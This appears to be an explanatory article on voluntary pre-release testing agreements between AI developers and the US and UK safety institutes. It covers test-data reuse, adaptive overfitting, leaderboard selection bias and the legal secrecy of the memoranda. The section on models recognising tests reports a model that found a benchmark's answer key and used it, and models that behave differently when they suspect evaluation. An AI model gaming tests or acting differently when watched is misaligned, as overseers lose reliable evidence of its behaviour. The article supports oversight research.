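# Information-sharing agreements between AI developers and government safety institutes

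## What the agreements are and the two questions asked of them

Information-sharing agreements between AI developers and government safety institutes are voluntary arrangements in which a company gives a government body access to an AI model, usually before release, and the two exchange technical information about the model and the test results. The first formal US agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Such a memorandum sets out how two parties intend to work together and is not normally legally binding. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, lists access to major new models before and after their public release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and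 feedback from the institute to the companies on possible safety improvements. The United Kingdom's institute tests models under similar voluntary arrangements, and the two institutes have their own memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Companies and governments have not published most of the texts, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements, test reports and the documents that developers issue with new models.

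### Why governments test models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. This breadth also makes a frontier model hard to vet. An inspector can check a lift or a medicine against its intended use, but a model that helps a programmer repair code may also help an attacker break in, and when training ends its maker may not know everything it can do. Governments worry most that models could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological or chemical weapons. They also worry increasingly that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) could act outside the limits their makers set.

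The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall every copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can patch or withdraw a flawed model after release, though some users may already have exploited the flaw.

Developers test their own models. They told MPs that they would not release unsafe ones, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary of the same inquiry. But companies apply different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them. Private testing firms offer an outside check, but Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who favours mandatory reviews, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory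 AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances has some force because some knowledge that would help a weapons programme is secret, and a tester without it may not recognise a dangerous answer.

A pre-deployment test is a test by an outside body before a model is released. To run one, an institute needs access to the model, and ordinary access is not always enough. Developers fit their models with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters on inputs and outputs. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards held against that attempt, but little about what the model could do for somebody who got past them. The institute therefore needs a version with safeguards reduced or removed to test capability, and the version customers will use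 to test the safeguards.

The institute also needs technical information and time. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, gives an idea of what a government reviewer would ask for: details of the model's training, the developer's own safety tests and its deployment plans. The bill would allow 30 days for the evaluation, with a possible 30 more. Time matters because, although even a brief search can show that a flaw exists, finding none is very weak evidence that none exist if testers searched for only a few days.

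### The two institutes

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its main role, including voluntary agreements, stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and its officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff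 at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both names abbreviate to AISI. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and how much this raises the annual budget depends on the period it covers. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at roughly a sixth, because it counts part of a government loan as well as the money from Congress. It also puts AISI's staff at more than three times the American institute's.

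Neither institute has had a general legal power to demand a model or block its release, and the evidence up to the start of December 2026 suggests this has not changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in mid-November, in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that the UK institute cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed statutory access to models, and powers to restrict or halt deployment, among the gaps in British law.

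Cyber security legislation may bring a change. On 19 October the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation still to follow. In both accounts the power would belong to the government, and neither describes a general right for AISI to see every new model. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from about the start of December, the Prime Minister still asks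 companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation.

In the United States, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the institute, according to Transformer in mid-2026. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary early government access and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer's bill would make reviews compulsory, but it would give the access to the National Security Agency, and by mid-November it had only been referred to committees. Members of Congress were still reworking their proposals for frontier AI on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

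The word "general" matters here because the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. According to Transformer, the institute appears to have tested the model in question days earlier, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

If an institute wants to keep its results from a developer or run one more test before launch, the developer can refuse. The institute also has to consider how asking could affect its access next year.

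### Telling the developer and telling the public

A test finding can go to the company that built the model, to the public, to both or to neither. People use "withholding" for both keeping a finding from the company and keeping it from the public, but the reasons for the two are almost entirely different.

Withholding from the developer means keeping test items or results from the company so that it cannot tune the model to them. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes a known set of questions, a pass is no longer much evidence of how the model would do on other questions. But a company that does not see the items or results cannot fix the flaws they reveal, or point out when evaluators have made a mistake in a test.

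Withholding from the public means leaving findings unpublished because the company or the government wants it. If a method for getting round a model's safeguards is published before the developer has fixed the flaw, people can use it to misuse the model. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and governments may regard the results as a matter of national security or find them awkward. These reasons have little to do with measurement. Withholding makes it harder for customers, legislators and other researchers to judge whether a release was sound. The Associated Press contrasts this with cars, for which US government researchers analyse crash-test data, share it with the public and set national safety standards.

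The US institute stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 but continued testing. This keeps its findings from the public but does not by itself keep them from the companies. Developers can also make findings public. OpenAI and Anthropic have used their system cards, the technical documents they issue with new models, to list flaws that the UK institute found.

An evaluator can share information with the developer and keep it from the public, but anything it publishes also reaches the developer. It can, however, divide a finding into parts: the test items, the model's answers, and the overall conclusion. An institute might publish the conclusion, show the developer the answers that reveal a dangerous flaw, and keep the remaining items for later use. If an agreement provides only for sharing "results", it is unclear which of these parts it covers.

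### The two questions and six points of comparison

Two questions apply to every agreement and every test:

- May the evaluator withhold findings, from the developer or from the public?
- Must the version that is released pass a final test that the developer has not seen or tuned against?

The first question is who decides what is disclosed. An institute that can choose to withhold a dangerous detail has more control than one that needs the company's consent to publish anything, even if the public sees no difference. Similarly, an institute may keep its test items private for years without an agreed right to do so, in which case it has to negotiate if a developer asks for them.

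The answer to the second question is yes only if the developer has stopped changing the model, the test items are new to the model, and the model must pass to be released. This requires part of a yes to the first question, because items that the evaluator has to hand over in advance cannot serve as a final test. But a right to withhold items is not enough, because the company could still alter the model after the institute tests it.

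Six points of fact make it possible to answer both questions for a given case, and to compare one case with another.

1. Who receives the findings. Besides the developer and the public there are other government departments and the partner institute abroad, and each may get a different level of detail.

2. Who may publish them. The right may lie with the institute, with the developer, or with either subject to the other's consent. If only the developer can publish, it also chooses which findings to include and how to word them.

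3. The length of the testing window, which runs from the evaluator's first access to the model's release or to the deadline for results. A window long enough for one set of tests may be too short for a feedback round, in which the evaluator reports, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the evaluator may test again.

4. The version tested. Developers save many versions of a model during its development, known as checkpoints, and may continue training after an institute has examined one of them. They may also change the filters around a model whose weights stay the same. In both cases the result describes a close relative of the product, and how close is often something only the developer knows.

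5. Whether the release version faced unseen items. A held-out test is one whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the model. A final untouched test is a held-out test that the evaluator runs once, on the version to be released, after the last change. Early tests on a checkpoint can use unseen items and still fall short of this, if nobody tests the finished version.

6. What follows from a bad result. The developer might do nothing, add a safeguard, delay the launch or cancel it. Because neither institute can block a release, the answer normally lies in the company's own commitments or in powers that some other part of government holds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to keep testing and enforcement apart by law as well, with AISI supplying technical evidence and a new, separate regulator able to delay or prohibit deployment.

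## How feedback from a test can spoil the test

A test is no longer held out once its results influence the model. Suppose a model goes through several feedback rounds with the same test, as happened in government safeguard testing in 2025, and the developer then releases the version with the best score. The developer used the scores to choose which changes to keep, so the test helped shape the model even though no test item entered the training data, and a good final score partly reflects that influence.

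Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Overfitting means that a model fits the items in a data set better than the wider population they represent. It is adaptive when each new choice depends on earlier results. It can happen by chance or through good-faith efforts to correct faults in the model.

### Passing by luck

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 5% of the requests it should refuse. An evaluator tries 200 such requests and passes the model if it fails on at most six (3%). The model will fail on ten on average, so it should not pass. But the number of failures varies with the choice of requests, and about 12% of the time it will be six or fewer.

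Now suppose the developer makes ten versions, none of them any safer, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten fail the test is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, so at least one passes about 72% of the time. In those cases, if the developer releases the version with the best score, it releases a model that has passed the test but is exactly as dangerous as the original. On 200 new requests, that version's chance of passing would again be 12%.

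In practice the errors are not independent, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same requests. Ten identical copies would be no more likely to pass than one. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the effect of this overlap in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, for a company that privately scores 27 variants of a language model and enters the best one on a leaderboard. In the scenarios they tried, the 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how closely their scores moved together. If the ten versions in the example were equivalent to four independent attempts, at least one would pass about 41% of the time.

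A longer test makes it much less likely that a bad version passes by luck. With 2,000 requests and the same 3% limit, a version with a 5% failure rate would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator could instead keep the 200 requests and allow only three failures, which would cut the chance that at least one of ten bad versions would pass to about 9%. But then a much safer version, with a 2% failure rate, would fail more than half the time. To choose the right limit, the evaluator also has to know how many versions the developer tried.

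### Repairing what the test found

Feedback also lets the developer fix real flaws, which can distort the score even without luck. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests, and the failures are of 20 equally common kinds, such as failures on requests in a rare language or requests split over several messages. Each kind then accounts for a quarter of a percentage point. In a test of 360 requests, the model will fail about 18 times, and those failures will typically cover about 12 of the 20 kinds.

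The developer studies the report and fixes all 12 kinds completely. The old test now reads 0%, but a fresh test reads about 2% because the other eight kinds remain.

The model's actual failure rate fell from 5% to 2%, but the old test shows a fall from 5% to 0%, which suggests that nothing is left to fix. The error would have been larger if the developer had only taught the model to refuse those 18 requests as worded, instead of repairing whole kinds of failure. The old test would still show 0%, while a fresh one would show almost 5%.

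### The theory of reused test data

There is a simple formula for the case in which nobody reacts to the results. If a developer fixes k versions in advance and an evaluator tests them all on the same n items, the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n),

as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out. The required number of items grows only with the logarithm of k. To be 95% sure that every score is right to within two percentage points, an evaluator needs about 4,600 items for one version and about 7,500 for ten.

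The guarantee fails once the second version depends on the first version's score, because the model and the test items are then no longer independent. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the resulting error can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each record 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. They put 10,000 records in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, kept back for checking. They then selected 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and checked it on the same holdout set. It scored over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

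Their remedy is a reusable holdout, which limits how much the analyst can learn from each check. One version of it, an algorithm named Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns little more than that the result held up. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, B. When the budget runs out it stops answering. To answer m questions to within τ, with an overall chance of error of β, the holdout needs a number of items of the order of

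[ln(m/β) / τ²] × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The part in square brackets is what m questions would require if the analyst chose them all in advance. Adaptation multiplies this by a factor that depends mainly on B, the number of times the analyst's results may fail to hold up. An analyst who seldom overfits can therefore ask very many questions.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so contestants cannot learn from small accidental gains. Its error after k submissions is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3).

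Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, published nearly exact scores, and Blum and Hardt showed that an attacker could exploit them. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least as well as a coin toss, and combines them by majority vote. The combined entry scores well on the scored items but does no better than chance on any others. The gap between its score and its true accuracy grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored items, so a hundred times as many submissions make the gap ten times as large. With the Ladder, the scoring method Blum and Hardt proposed, the error barely grows.

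To protect its tests, Kaggle kept part of the test data off the public leaderboard and used it for the final ranking, which can change who wins. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one contestant's record of a Kaggle competition in which choosing between two models by public score would have meant picking the weaker one. That model scored 0.856 on the public part and 0.832 on the reserved part, while the other scored 0.844 and 0.860.

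Preregistration addresses a different problem, which is that researchers can change the rules after seeing the results. They write down their hypothesis, their analysis and what will count as success before they collect or look at the data. An evaluator of AI models could likewise fix the items, scoring rules, pass mark and number of attempts in advance. Nobody could then drop awkward items or move the pass mark, but preregistration does not undo the exposure of items that have already been used. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a procedure that partly combines the two ideas. Scientists explore freely on one set of data, then check their hypotheses against a reserved set before publication and receive only yes-or-no answers.

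The simplest remedy is to use a fresh sample for the final test. According to Dwork and colleagues, collecting a new holdout each time was previously the only approach known to be safe. It requires no special algorithm and gives an unbiased estimate for the version tested, however the developer arrived at that version. But fresh samples don't prevent a developer from passing by chance after repeated attempts. If a developer can take a new 200-request test after every failure, a version with a 5% failure rate has about a 73% chance of passing within ten attempts. The evaluator therefore has to run the final test only once or set a pass mark that accounts for retries.

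### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

The best-known check found that tests were still useful after years of reuse, though this theory would suggest they should be close to worthless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and gathered 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

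The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused these drops. If later models had improved only because researchers tuned them to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they found that different ways of selecting images from the same pool moved average accuracy by about 14 points. They did not rule out every form of overfitting, since their comparison would not have revealed a loss that affected all models equally.

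*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little sign of severe overfitting. One possible reason is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements, roughly as the Ladder would make them do. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) mentions another possible reason, which is that models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, leaving less room to overfit to chance patterns in the test data.

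In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) examined a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They gave AI research agents eight machine-learning tasks and a validation set, which is data for comparing successive attempts. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. A fresh agent could also largely reproduce the results from a description of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which cannot hold much information about the quirks of particular validation items. But the agents could overfit badly when they had the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data.

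These findings are reassuring about rankings, but probably less so about safety tests. When a safety test has a pass mark, a model passes if its failure rate is low enough, so the level of its score matters. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, the best ImageNet model's score fell from 83% to 72% on a test they had built to match the original. Safety feedback can also be more detailed. A competitor on an image benchmark typically saw an overall accuracy figure, whereas a developer with a detailed safety report sees which requests got through and works on fixing them. The developer's position is closer to that of the agents that could see the validation data, even if the developer does not want to game the test.

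### Language-model leaderboards

Studies of language-model leaderboards since 2025 show how selection works when companies have a commercial interest in the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there just before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard, and that Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard. Companies did not have to publish every result, and the paper concludes that the freedom to choose the best score biased the rankings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the platform, thanked the researchers for their feedback and said it planned improvements. Arena users write their own prompts, so companies had no fixed set of questions to learn,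 but a company could still benefit from choosing among many variants.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on each of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they compared 173 models, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%. They attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck, which is slightly more than the median gain of 0.8 points by which a new model took the lead in 2025. To check their method, they chose the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The leader's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. The error is larger here partly because half a test is noisier than a whole one. They also point out that an evaluator cannot remove the bias just by keeping the tasks secret,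 because it comes from chance in the choice of tasks.

Many leaderboard gaps are too small to mean much. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it, and 391 of them lacked statistical support, even without adjusting for hidden variants.

A test is also easier to exploit when its feedback is more detailed. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with several tasks, by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. They used the feedback to build one final combination, and counted how often it came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the benchmark revealed only new records for the overall score, and in 95.2% when it revealed task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task.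 Their theory attributes this to the number of criteria, since more criteria give an entry many more ways to count as the best at something. With a fixed number of criteria, the test has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, to stay reliable. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test has to grow with √k.

A government report that covers cyber-attacks, biology and safeguards separately gives the more revealing kind of feedback. But the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than an institute could handle in a testing window of days or weeks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They found that requiring a larger margin before releasing a result reduced the number of false winners, but that too large a margin can hide real improvements.

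### Reporting some items and reserving others

Withholding information from the developer does more harm in safety testing than on a leaderboard, because a dangerous flaw that nobody reports stays in the model. In the repair example, full reporting lowered the failure rate from 5% to 2% but left a misleading score of 0%. With no reporting, the score would have remained accurate, but the failure rate would have stayed at 5%. If these were the only two options, the safer model with the misleading score would be better.

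But an evaluator can avoid most of this dilemma by using different items for feedback and for the final test. Before testing starts, it divides the items at random into a reporting set and a reserve. It tells the developer everything about the reporting set, including the requests that got through and the model's answers, and repeats this for as many rounds as time allows. It keeps the reserve untouched until the final test. In the example, the measured rate would then be 0% on the reporting set and about 2% on the reserve. Kaggle's reserved data and the held-out items in government benchmarks work on the same principle.

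If the reserve reveals a dangerous flaw, the evaluator should report that as well. With 360 requests in the reserve, about seven would get through, and these would typically expose about five of the eight remaining kinds of failure. Once the developer fixed those five, the true failure rate would be about 0.75%. The measured rate on the reserve would be 0%, but the reserve would no longer be an untouched test, so another final test would need new items. The institute therefore needs a second reserve or a way of writing good items quickly. The developer has to accept a possible delay, which it may be reluctant to do shortly before a launch.

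The evaluator also has to divide the items carefully. If two items are the same request in slightly different words, both should go into the same set. Otherwise a narrow fix for the reported one will make the results on the reserve set look too good. If whole kinds of failure appear only in the reserve, those results will look too bad, because the developer had no chance to fix them. Splitting also makes each result less precise. At a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about two percentage points with 400 items and three with 200. If the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record the reserve items as they arrive, which is another reason to use them only once.

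### Models that recognise a test

Unseen items guard against tuning by the developer, but a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It could then do well on unseen items and behave worse in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends), the model said that it might be in a test. The paper also describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

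It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed findings. Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. The 9% therefore does not estimate how many test results were wrong. It may well understate how often models recognised a test, because it counts only cases where the model put its suspicion into words.

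## The US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, and their later versions

An evaluator can keep a reserve of test items that the developer has not seen only if their agreement leaves it free to. It is hard to tell whether the US institute's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic allow this, because NIST declined to release them. The evidence consists of announcements, press statements and the law that applies by default.

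### The announcement of August 2024

When NIST announced the memoranda on 29 August 2024, it mentioned access to models, joint research, and feedback to both companies on possible safety improvements. The institute planned to give this feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

Feedback to the developers was therefore a stated purpose from the start, and NIST did not mention withholding any test items. NIST said the agreements provided for access and joint research, but it described feedback as something the institute planned. It is therefore unclear whether the memoranda require the institute to report its findings or let it choose what to report and when.

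According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the agreements went further than the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let government staff examine the models. The US institute had already received information about an unreleased model from the UK institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and shared the results under a memorandum between the two institutes.

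The companies welcomed the arrangement in general terms. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the institute would rigorously test the company's models before widespread deployment. In Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said he hoped the work would offer a framework for the rest of the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for this testing to happen at the national level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interprets this as a dig at a Californian AI safety bill that was then awaiting the governor's decision. Unlike the voluntary memoranda, the bill would have imposed penalties on companies that broke it.

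### The refusal to release the texts

A NIST spokesperson said the agency was not sharing the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities," according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The phrase could refer to launch dates, how testers connect to an unreleased model, or the whole agreement. NIST does not appear to have released any part of the texts since.

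Disclosure of related documents can be slow. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for records on a newer arrangement, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. It requested the full text, the names of the companies involved and the framework's legal authority (Protect Democracy, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). One of its lawyers, Deana El-Mallawany, told the court that none of the four had produced any records by that date (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026). Two had not acknowledged the request, and a third had asked her to paste it into an e-mail because it could not accept attachments. The court does not appear to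 have ruled yet.

Even if the requests succeed in full, they might reveal nothing about the 2024 memoranda, because they concern the 2026 framework, and the one addressed to the Commerce Department went to its export-control bureau, not to NIST. In Congress, Senator Ted Budd has pressed for the institute's findings, which it stopped publishing in June 2026, but the terms of the memoranda are in separate documents.

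### What US law protects by default

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any non-exempt parts it can reasonably separate. Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold exempt material only if they foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

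Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", and a company counts as a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a memorandum would provide that assurance.

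A model's weights, a company's internal safety tests and its launch plans should fit this exemption easily. The memoranda are a harder case because the government negotiated their terms and did not simply obtain them from the companies. The institute's own findings are harder still. If government scientists discover that a model gives dangerous help, they produced that information themselves, but their report might also reveal something confidential about how the model works. An agency may therefore have to review a report line by line, and it could rely on other exemptions for some parts, such as the one for properly classified information.

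FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not by themselves forbid it to release them. The prohibition comes from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. An employee who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and also loses the job. The Act covers information that officials learn from an examination by their agency, and a model test could well count as one. Officials have legal authority to disclose information if FOIA requires it. Otherwise, their safest course is to get the company's consent.

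A 1987 executive order also gives companies a chance to object. An agency considering the release of confidential commercial information generally has to notify the company that supplied it, and the company can sue to stop the release. Even if the memoranda contain no secrecy clause, NIST's staff have good reason to be cautious, because an official who discloses too much risks prosecution, while disclosing too little normally risks only a lawsuit against the agency.

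### A stronger shield that may not apply

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, would give more protection. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a joint research project. The governing statute, the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, forbids the disclosure of confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect the project's own results from disclosure, including under FOIA, for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. This could cover the institute's own test results, which Exemption 4 protects least.

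The institute has also signed CRADAs with other kinds of organisation, including Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. In October 2026 Scale released the partnership's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. A Scale executive told FedScoop that it was essential to use questions the models had never seen and to hold the data out, because models overfit to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale has already run roughly 30 frontier models on the questions, so the questions' value as unseen items will depend on who could record them and how often evaluators reuse them.

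The other partner is OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that the data's owners want to keep private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two are studying how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. If this works, it could ease the problem of developers recording reserve items when they reach company servers. NIST has not said that it uses the method in its tests of frontier models.

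There is no public evidence that a CRADA governs the testing of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined a NIST research consortium whose members generally had to sign a CRADA, but the consortium is separate from the testing memoranda. NIST publicly called its arrangement with OpenMined a CRADA, but called its arrangements with the developers memoranda or agreements. This suggests that the testing rests on something less formal, though a company can sign both a CRADA and a memorandum.

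### The renegotiated and new agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs". The Action Plan dates from July 2025, so the institute probably completed the new versions between then and May 2026. It is not known which clauses changed.

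Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts all five major US frontier developers as participants, but its five do not include Meta, which had released its Llama models with open weights. Anthropic kept its agreement despite a dispute with the Pentagon, which in March had designated the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

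The 2026 announcement gives more detail than the 2024 one. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first memoranda, including some of unreleased advanced models. It is unclear how many took place before a model's release, because the agreements also provide for testing afterwards.

Developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, as capability testing requires. Customers will use a different version, so these tests cannot also serve as a final test of the product.

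The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which could affect both kinds of withholding. Classified results stay out of public reports, and company employees without clearances may not be able to see them either. An evaluator could also write test items from classified information that no developer could have used in training, which would provide a reserve of unseen items even if the agreement does not provide for one. NIST has not disclosed whether the institute does this, or how many of the companies' staff hold clearances.

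According to NIST, information-sharing under the agreements is meant to drive "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The institute still intends its tests to help developers improve their models, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits its evaluations with concrete security improvements at both companies. The word "voluntary" indicates that a developer may decline to act on a finding.

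Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the institute convenes on AI and national security. NIST adds that the agreements are designed to be flexible enough to allow quick responses to advances in AI. This plausibly means that the texts are general and that the institute and the developer settle the testing window and the version separately for each model.

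In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, described a collaboration to test the company's frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the UK institute.

Six days after the announcement, its web page had disappeared. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later redirected to the institute's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* mentions the removal in its account of a struggle over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry officials, but the reason for it is unknown. Testing continued,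 according to Transformer's sources, but the removal made the terms harder to check. A NIST e-mail bulletin preserves the opening of the announcement, but not the passages on reduced safeguards, classified testing and voluntary improvements.

### Should the terms stay secret?

The argument for confidentiality begins with the companies' ability to withdraw. An institute that cannot demand a model has to persuade a developer to hand over a version with its safeguards removed, which would be valuable to a thief and embarrassing to the developer if the press reported on it. A developer that expects its launch plans or weaknesses to become public may offer less access or provide it later. Publishing a list of evaluations could also reveal products that a company has not announced, and describing how testers reach an unreleased model might help an attacker reach it too.

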